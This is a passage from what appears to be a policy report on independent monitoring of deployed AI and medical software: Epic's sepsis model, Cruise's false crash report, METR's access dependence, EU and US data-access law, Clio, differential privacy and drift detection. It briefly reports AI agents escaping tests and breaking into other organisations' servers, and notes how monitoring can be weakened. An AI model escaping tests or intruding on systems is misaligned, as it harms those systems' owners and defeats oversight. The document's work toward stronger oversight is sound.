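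*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's own figures were between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

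Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that in practice the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the findings. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model. In the same story, the researchers complained about the growing number of confidential vendor documents on performance that no independent expert had reviewed.

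One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use to charge for treatment and which give little indication of when the illness began. The Michigan team thought this definition was imprecise and of little use to doctors or patients. A buyer who saw only the AUC could not have known how much it depended on the definition of sepsis.

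Outside tests of the first model have varied widely, so the Michigan result doesn't settle how well it performs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Differences between hospitals account for some of that spread. A comparison of nine hospitals found that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

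Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The company replaced the old definition of sepsis with a clinical one, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, and trained the model on each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had told the researchers in a video meeting that its own tests gave 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the study supported the vendor's figures. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

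Even an honestly reported AUC leaves a lot out. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't yet available, and Wong and colleagues followed that advice. At Michigan this excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases, because those patients met the definition of sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. An alarm set to catch 60% of the remaining cases would catch only about 42% of all cases (0.6 × 0.699). The AUC also depends on how predictions are counted, and it fell to between 0.75 and 0.86 when the researchers tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours instead of judging the whole hospital stay.

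The improvement has also been slow to reach patients. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, while 95 had moved to the new one. Researchers at a hospital that happened to have the necessary skills ran the Michigan test, and no public authority had ordered it.

Some deployers also have conflicts of interest. An investigation by the medical news site STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic defended its sepsis model by citing a 7% fall in sepsis deaths at Yale after the model was introduced there. A hospital that receives incentive payments has less reason to look for bad results, though the payments don't prove that any hospital hid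 one.

### Cruise's crash report

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, failed to disclose in a legally required report that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet.

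The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after such a crash. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Cruise employees summarized the crash for NHTSA by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but that part failed to play. The written report they filed that afternoon also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but another report ten days after the crash still did not correct the account.

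NHTSA says it discovered the omission from Cruise's written reports by watching the video, which it had requested. Cruise therefore didn't hide all the evidence, but anyone who relied on the reports alone would have recorded a much less serious failure. Cruise later amended four other crash reports to add detail. The case is a reason to collect original recordings as well as the company's description of them.

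California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence, Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also had to submit a plan for better reporting and tell the agency about miles driven, traffic violations and significant software updates for at least two years. It then admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement.

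SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) also reports a $112,500 fine from California's utilities commission and a settlement with the injured woman reportedly worth $8–12 million. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, well below the reported settlement. The risk of losing permission to operate probably gave a company of this size a much stronger reason to report honestly than the fines did.

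### Evaluators who depend on laboratories

A small group of specialists evaluates general-purpose models. Among the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not appear to depend on fees from any one laboratory. Its greater weakness is that it relies on the companies for access. For its Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see unpublished evidence. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but they could decide which of that evidence METR made public.

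OpenAI brought METR in again after its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

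That statement helps readers judge the findings, but it doesn't make the investigators independent. On the forum LessWrong, a critic of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents and for free use of its models. The critic concluded that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. That conclusion goes a little far, since the investigation did reveal how the agents behaved. But an evaluator that expects to need another invitation has a reason to soften a finding, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

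In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight.

Evaluators also depend on a company's employees to explain its systems. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, shortly before the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

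Korbak says that OpenAI told him in person, with nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes Balesni's account. He says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

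In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three said they feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow what outside evaluators can see. They also said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to an internal memo, the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, and OpenAI repeated its commitment to outside evaluation. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

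OpenAI had not disclosed the specific violations when Forlini wrote, so outsiders could not judge who was right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, but an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safer to tell an evaluator less. That would damage outside monitoring even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals.

### The vendors' side

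One serious argument for vendors doing much of the monitoring themselves is that they have the fullest data. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, want an international body, independent of AI developers, to look for systems that escape human control. They consider steady funding from outside the industry the most valuable single step. But they acknowledge that outsiders have no access to many of the most revealing traces, such as internal logs and a model's telemetry (the operating data it sends back automatically).

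Vendors also understand their products better than anyone else. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for a thorough internal investigation and for providing information the government could not otherwise have obtained. A vendor's figures can also be right, as with the second Epic model, and an outside monitor using a poor definition could do worse.

Liability gives vendors a further reason to find faults early. It works best when the harm is sudden and the cause is obvious, as when a car drags someone along a street. A patient whose scan waited nine minutes longer because software failed to flag it will probably never sue, so liability is a weaker safeguard in such cases.

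Outside monitoring costs money and can duplicate work. In Gujarat, the new audit fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, and the back-checks cost extra. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts Epic's model to test it locally, which could mean hundreds of studies of one product. Some of that work is necessary, because the cutoff score that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across their four health systems. But the hospitals could share definitions and software instead of each developing their own.

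Sharing confidential data with more organisations also gives thieves more places to steal it from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

Most of these arguments support letting vendors collect the data much more than they support letting vendors define failure or decide when to report it. Epic's billing-code definition and Cruise's omission did not result from a lack of data or expertise.

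### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | Experience so far | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies shopping for a lenient monitor | Part of the successful Gujarat package | Needs several competent monitors |
| Pooled funding | Fees that depend on pleasing the client | Part of the Gujarat package, with research money | Access; control of the fund |
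| Back-checks and pay for accuracy | Skipped work and softened results | Part of the Gujarat package | Needs an agreed measure |
| Disclosure | Conflicts that readers don't know about | US rules of 2003 cover auditors' other work for clients | The conflict itself |
| Rotation | Long, cosy relationships | Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports | The next client also pays |
| Cooling-off periods, during which a monitor's staff may not join a company they assessed, or the reverse | Leniency in the hope of a job | Untested in the Gujarat experiment | Keeps scarce experts out of work they know |
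| Bans on dual roles | Leniency to protect other income, such as consulting fees | US law limits what auditors may sell to companies they audit | The audit fee itself |

Financial regulators have mostly chosen the milder remedies. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body to oversee company auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. Three former heads of its securities regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but this was not adopted. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to be paid in advance, which makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee after a poor rating. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

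Separating roles can help inside a company too. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business. The gap between the two teams' ratings predicted later downgrades. An AI provider could have its monitoring staff report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on sales or user growth. The company would still decide what to publish, so separating these roles would improve its own quality monitoring more than it would help a regulator.

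For medical software, a regulator could copy much of the Gujarat design. It could charge each vendor a fee based on use, randomly assign approved teams to hospitals, and have a second team re-read a fifth of each team's cases. Hospitals would supply the outcomes, but neither they nor the vendor could choose the team or stop its work. A pilot with one widely used product would show whether false reporting is common enough to justify the cost.

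There are too few evaluators of advanced general-purpose models for random assignment to help much yet. Cooling-off periods could make the shortage worse, because researchers move between laboratories and evaluators and often train at one before working at the other. A short ban on assessing a recent employer would do less harm than a ban on changing jobs. The more urgent reform is to take control of access away from the company. An authority could appoint an evaluator for a fixed term, with a legal right to see specified systems and records, so that it would not lose future access by writing a critical report.

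The authority and the company should also agree in writing on which subjects the company's staff may discuss with the evaluator, and the authority should give both sides someone independent to consult in doubtful cases. The agreement would protect trade secrets, and an employee in Korbak's position would know what he was allowed to say. If the company later dismissed him, the authority could check the company's reasons against the agreement.

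## Legal powers and technical channels for getting the data

A guaranteed right of access is useful to an evaluator only if someone has kept the necessary records. EU law now gives authorities strong powers to demand data, although some of the most useful powers do not apply until 2027 or 2028. Under US law, authorities mostly receive plans and incident reports.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act places its main monitoring duties on providers of high-risk systems. These systems include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used in listed areas such as education and the courts. A bleed detector would normally count as high-risk, but a general chatbot would normally not. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk.

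The central provision is Article 72, which the EU amended in July 2026. The text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires a provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance for as long as the system is in use, and to write a plan for doing so. The data, which can come from deployers or other sources, are meant to let the provider judge whether its system still complies with the Act. Authorities can demand the plan as part of the technical documentation, but Article 72 does not require the provider to send anyone the data.

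The amendment also weakened the plan. *Chapter IX*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, prints the old and new wording together. The old version required the European Commission to issue a binding template, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The new version calls for guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. The Commission had proposed dropping the harmonised plan to give businesses more flexibility. Many providers will probably use the template anyway, because it is the easiest way to satisfy an inspector. But two makers of bleed detectors could still comply while measuring different things, so an authority would be unable to compare their products.

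The logging rules come closer to giving an authority raw data. Under the Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and hand them over if an authority makes a reasoned request. If the software runs on a hospital's own computers, the hospital may hold the logs, and the authority would have to ask the hospital for them.

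Because logs need only be kept for six months, an authority that inspects a system once a year could find half the year's logs gone, even though the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. For other systems, the log has to cover events "relevant" to risk and monitoring. A vendor could read that as excluding the alarm threshold in force on a given day, which is needed to explain a sudden rise in false alarms.

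*Article 74* gives national authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data the provider used to train, validate and test it, remotely if appropriate. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests based on the provider's data and documents have failed to settle the matter. The training, validation and test data show how the provider built the system, not how it has behaved since. For behaviour in use, an authority has to rely on the logs or on its general powers under EU product law. It can check the logs against one figure, the accuracy that the provider must declare in the instructions for use.

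None of this helps much yet, because the logging duty doesn't start until 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The guidance on monitoring plans could therefore arrive only three months before the first providers need it.

### General-purpose models and chatbots

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the Commission has had stronger powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It exercises them through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation providers must write and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

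The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for every level of access that a provider's own employees have. That can include the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the means to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for testing. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's access, as far as a sound and confidential evaluation requires. This can keep the provider from seeing the test questions and training its next model to pass them.

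An expert appointed by the Commission does not need the company's goodwill. The Commission must consider the expert's ties to any provider, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but the Commission decides. METR has no comparable protection when it works by invitation.

Requiring authorities to review documents first is a weakness. To check compliance, the AI Office may evaluate a model only if the provider's information is "insufficient", and national authorities face a similar condition for source code. But a reply can look complete and still leave out the worst part, as Cruise's crash report did, so an authority may never find a reason to ask for more. The AI Office can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate systemic risks (large-scale dangers to the public) without first showing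 that the documents are insufficient.

ChatGPT and similar products also come under the AI Office. *Article 75* makes it the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The exceptions include AI in regulated products, so the national authority still supervises a bleed detector even if its maker also built the model. If a national authority cannot get the information it needs about the model underlying a high-risk system, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply any information it considers relevant, within 30 days.

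The July amendment added investigative powers for these cases, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces. The AI Office can send a company a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, though any answer it gives must be correct. It can also issue a binding decision. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The AI Office can also order a company to retain data, which could stop logs from being deleted after six months. However, all of these powers are for checking compliance with the Act, and Article 72 does not cover a chatbot that is not high-risk, so an investigation of sycophancy in ChatGPT would probably have to rely on the rules for the underlying model.

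So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. On 1 September it said it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relies on a report by the news site Euractiv, says the letters to those 30 companies concerned copyright, and that only a separate group of selected developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety, including how they monitor the use of their models after release. So quite few companies may have had to explain their monitoring.

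In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. But on 6 December the Commission still said publicly that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during internal tests.

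The AI Office also needs people who can analyse the data it receives. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) says that the unit overseeing the most powerful models is small and that there are even fewer qualified outside evaluators. He cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

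### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they apply safety standards. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can report them too (California Governor's Office, 2025). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a report includes the date and nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. This information would not let an official calculate how often a model fails.

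The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state does not see the assessment itself.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

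The federal government has no equivalent law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Access before release may help officials test a model, but it produces no data on what happens once people use it.

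| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the authority sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 72 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | A plan; the provider keeps the data |
| EU, logging rules | Same dates | Raw logs, on request, if the provider controls them |
| EU, Article 74 | Same dates for high-risk duties | Documents and raw development data; source code as a last resort |
| EU, Articles 91 and 92 | In use since August 2026 | Documents and written answers, then possibly the model itself |
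| California, SB 53 | In force | A published plan, incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A published plan and incident reports |
| US executive order | Voluntary | The model before release |

### Six channels

The authority needs a way to receive the data, whatever its legal powers. The ratings here are rough, and a good contract or a hostile company could change any of them.

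| Channel | Cost to the authority | Delay | Coverage | Can the provider filter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reports | Low | Months | Whatever the provider summarises | Very easily |
| Logs on request | Moderate | Weeks | Every recorded event, until the logs expire | Yes, by recording little or deleting early |
| Standing telemetry feed | High at first | Minutes to days | All use on the provider's servers, but no outcomes | With difficulty, though it writes the software behind the feed |
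| Data from deployers | High, with many separate agreements | Weeks to months | Real outcomes, at the sites that take part | Mainly through contracts |
| Data donated by users | Moderate | Days to weeks | Volunteers only | Hardly, unless it makes exporting data difficult |
| Public access to the product | Low | Hours | Test inputs, not real use | Yes, if it recognises the tester |

*Regulating AI Agents* gives the strongest reason for a standing feed. AI agents take long sequences of actions with little supervision, and the paper argues that regulators who check only intermittently are not equipped to follow them or step in. But a feed of complete records would be expensive and would fill the authority's servers with private conversations. An official who receives millions of records a day may also miss an important one and be held accountable for missing it.

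A smaller feed would carry only daily totals and a fingerprint of each day's log. The provider makes the fingerprint by running the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single character in the log produces a completely different code, and nobody can work out the contents from the code. The authority stores the codes. If it asks for a log months later, it repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that the log has changed since the provider sent the code.

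The fingerprint cannot show that the log was complete in the first place, so the authority also needs a count from somebody else. The Geneva hospital ran about 718 scans a month through its bleed detector. If it sent 718 in one month and the vendor's log held only 690, the hospital's own records would show that 28 were missing. The gap might have an innocent cause, such as the scattered logs that Rao and colleagues describe, so both sides need to agree on when a day's log is final.

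Data from deployers are the best source on harm because they include the outcomes. Under Article 72, deployers are already expected to give some of these data to the provider. An authority could ask deployers for a copy at the same time, before the provider has processed the data. The number of deployers makes this difficult, since one vendor may have hundreds of hospital customers, each with its own lawyers and computer systems.

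The company that makes a chatbot is often its only deployer, so users are the main alternative source of data. Many chatbots let users download their history, which they can give to a researcher. The provider cannot choose which users do this. But a panel of volunteers is usually too small to reveal rare harms such as psychosis, especially if the people affected are less likely to take part.

### How Clio summarises conversations

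The provider therefore holds the only full record of what happens in a chatbot, and that record consists of private conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, is a way of learning from such conversations without employees having to read them. An AI model does the reading, in these steps:

1. The model goes through each conversation and extracts a few facts, such as the topic, the language and the number of turns. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
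2. A program converts each short description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. The model writes a title and a summary for each cluster, again without identifying details.
4. The system drops clusters that contain too few users or conversations.
5. The model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify a person.
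6. It groups the clusters under broader headings, and analysts browse the result.

Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics the company already knew, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The company then ran it on a million real conversations. Clio also found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. Checking one conversation at a time would have missed the network, because no single conversation broke the rules.

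Setting a minimum cluster size protects individuals but also hides rare harms. At the rate OpenAI estimated, about 70 users in a sample of 100,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the minimum is 100 users, those 70 cannot form their own cluster. They will either be left out or end up in a larger cluster with a harmless title such as "emotional support". A minimum of ten would make them visible, but a summary of ten people's delusions might let a relative recognise one of them.

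An authority that already knows what it is looking for does better to have the model answer one question about every conversation ("Does the user show signs of losing touch with reality?") and report only the total. A total such as 70 in 100,000 reveals nothing about any one person. Clustering is more useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to ask about, such as sycophancy before April 2025.

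With either method, the company runs the software. It picks the model, writes the instructions and sets the minimum size, and each choice can make a problem look smaller. A regulator that wants to rely on the results should at least set the question and the minimum size, keep a record of the exact instructions, and have the company run them unchanged each month.

### Aggregate queries and secure rooms

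Totals can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose an authority asks a hospital how many patients had a bleed that the software missed in a given month, then asks the same question about patients under 90. If the answers are 53 and 52, and the hospital treated only one patient aged 90 or over that month, anyone who sees both answers knows that the software missed that patient's bleed.

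Differential privacy is a mathematical defence against this. Before releasing a count, the system adds random noise:

published count = true count + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. Adding or removing any one patient changes the probability of any particular answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.5 that factor is about 1.65, so someone who sees an answer learns little about whether a given patient was in the data. At the same ε, the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.8.

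The added noise barely affects large counts. If the true number of bleeds is 331, the published figure will usually be within a few of that. But if a hospital had three missed bleeds of a particular type, the published figure could easily be zero or six, which is useless for deciding whether to investigate. Repeated queries also weaken the privacy protection. Ten queries at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 5, and the factor e^ε rises from 1.65 to about 148. An authority therefore has to decide in advance which questions are worth asking, or accept more noise in each answer.

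Where small numbers matter, a secure room works better. Approved people read the real records on a machine they cannot copy from, and a second person checks anything they want to take out. The EU already has similar rules for its own case files. When a company accused by the Commission needs to see evidence containing someone else's secrets, the implementing regulation lets named outside lawyers and technical experts read it, if necessary only on the Commission's premises, while the company gets a redacted copy. An expert who goes to work for the company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must report it.

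The same arrangement could let an authority's experts read a provider's conversations. The person who checks what leaves the room has a lot of power over the findings and so should not work for the provider.

Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but they rarely justify refusing to share any data. EU authorities and their experts must keep what they learn confidential, and a regulator seldom needs to know how a model works to count its errors. But secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so researchers cannot use them to check a company's claims. Article 75a also lets the AI Office use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which on its face would stop it from building a consumer protection case on the same records.

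The AI Act lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but only if they share the data with nobody and delete them once they have corrected the bias. This protects the people concerned, but it may also leave an authority with a provider's statement that the bias is gone and no data to check it with. The authority would do better to repeat the test on new cases from a hospital that can lawfully supply them.

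### A minimum request for one system

A request for data works best if it is short enough for a busy hospital to answer. Suppose that an authority wants to monitor a bleed detector in 20 hospitals the size of Geneva's. Until August 2028 it could not rely on the AI Act's logging duty and would need medical device law or the hospitals' and vendor's agreement. It could ask for these fields on each scan:

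| Field | Who supplies it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coded scan number and hospital | Both | Joins the two files without using names |
| Time the scan arrived and time of the result | Vendor | Shows delays |
| Result (flagged, not flagged or not processed) and raw score | Vendor | Includes failures that an accuracy figure leaves out |
| Software version, fingerprint of the model file and alarm threshold | Vendor | Ties each result to the exact system that produced it |
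| Scanner model, and patient's sex and age band | Hospital | Shows changes in the inputs and effects on particular groups |
| Whether doctors saw the result, and whether it reordered the queue | Hospital | Separates silent trials from real use |
| Time a radiologist opened the scan | Hospital | Measures waiting |
| Final report: bleed or no bleed, and type | Hospital | Provides the ground truth |

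The vendor and the hospital send their files separately, so neither can adjust its answers to match the other's. The request leaves out names, images and free text.

Two hospitals may run the same version with different thresholds, so a version number alone is not enough to identify each hospital's setup. The vendor also supplies a list of every update, however small, and the date each hospital received it.

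The 20 hospitals would produce about 14,350 scans a month. The vendor reports all of them, along with the totals received, processed and rejected. The hospitals fill in their fields for one scan in ten, or about 72 per hospital each month. The authority picks these scans at random, and only after the month has ended and the vendor has sent the fingerprint of its log, so nobody can know beforehand which ones it will pick.

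At Geneva's rate of bleeding, the sample would contain about 220 bleeds. If the software catches 84% of them, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 220) ≈ 0.048

or about five percentage points either way. That is good enough for a monthly figure across all the hospitals. A single hospital would contribute only about 11 bleeds a month, so the authority would have to combine roughly a year of data before saying much about any one of them.

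The vendor and the hospitals keep their full logs for two years, which allows for a yearly review and another year to investigate its findings. The vendor also keeps a working copy of each version for the same period, so that someone can rerun it on stored scans. After two years, the authority deletes its sample and keeps only the totals, unless a case is open.

**Contact for corrections.** The vendor, each hospital and the authority each name a person who can correct errors and who must answer queries within ten working days. A correction goes in as a new entry with a date and a reason, and the original entry stays. If the vendor believes a final report is wrong, a radiologist from another hospital rereads the scan in a secure room, without knowing the software's result or the first radiologist's conclusion.

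## Detecting drift in performance

An authority could use the files from the 20 hospitals to calculate the bleed detector's sensitivity every month. A fall from 84% in May to 80% in June could mean that the software has got worse or that the patients have changed. It could also be chance, because the margin of error on 220 bleeds is about five percentage points. To judge this, the authority compares each month with a baseline and works out how large a difference chance alone could produce. It can compare the scans, the software's answers and, once the final reports arrive, the accuracy of those answers.

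### Setting a baseline

A vendor's test results make a poor baseline because they come from other hospitals' patients and scanners. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests that a hospital define the normal characteristics of its inputs when it accepts a system and re-evaluate the system if they change. For a bleed detector, these would include patients' ages and the scanner models. The baseline can also include the share of scans the software flags and its accuracy on the hospital's own early cases.

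The baseline needs enough cases to make later comparisons meaningful. If a tool catches 45 of the first 50 bleeds, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a later reading of 84% would be weak evidence of a decline. The baseline should also cover a full year where possible, so that seasonal changes aren't mistaken for drift.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. If a monitor compares each month only with the month before, a tool that loses one point of sensitivity a month can lose ten points in ten months without raising an alarm. Vendors will reasonably want a new baseline after an update, but the authority should keep the old one as well, because a version can improve on a bad predecessor and still be bad, as the GPT-4o rollback showed.

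### Comparing inputs

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a scoring model. The same index works for patients. The monitor sorts them into groups, finds each group's old share e and new share a, and adds up

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that patients over 65 rise from 30% to 45% of those scanned:

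| Group | Old share e | New share a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.405 | 0.061 |
| 65 and under | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.241 | 0.036 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.097 |

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means a change that needs action. The share of older patients has grown by half, but the PSI is 0.097, just below the threshold for an alert.

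The result also depends on how the monitor groups patients. Suppose the older patients consist of people aged 66 to 79, whose share of all patients rose from 20% to 25%, and people aged 80 and over, whose share rose from 10% to 20%. With three groups instead of two, the PSI for the same patients is 0.117, which triggers an alert. Splitting a group never lowers the PSI, so a vendor that wants fewer alerts can choose broad groups. A regulator that accepts PSI figures should therefore specify the groups itself.

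The customary thresholds take no account of the number of cases, either. If nothing has changed and the baseline is large, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly

(number of groups − 1) / number of new cases

With two groups and Geneva's 718 monthly scans, the PSI expected from chance alone is about 0.001, so a PSI of 0.097 would be a real change even though it triggers no alert. With ten groups and only 50 cases, the PSI expected from chance is 0.18, and false alerts would be routine.

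Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured this effect on a standard dataset about adults' incomes. He simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift, using a PSI threshold of 0.2 and ten groups. The PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, on fewer than two days with 200, and on none with 300. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which accounts for sample size when comparing two distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. It also detected drift on up to 90% of the days on which Singh had introduced it. Singh writes that using a stricter threshold to correct for testing many variables greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed results list identical counts with and without the correction, so that claim needs another test.

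### Why input drift and accuracy can part ways

If the bleed detector works equally well at every age, an influx of older patients will not change its accuracy. An input alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the change may not affect the system's performance.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated the two experimentally. They altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the brightness, and ran two publicly available classifiers on the results. A detector that monitored the classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers it reduces an image to before giving an answer, raised an alarm in 97% of the tests. A detector that monitored the classifier's outputs did so in 52%. On unaltered images, each detector raised an alarm in only one or two of 30 tests per classifier.

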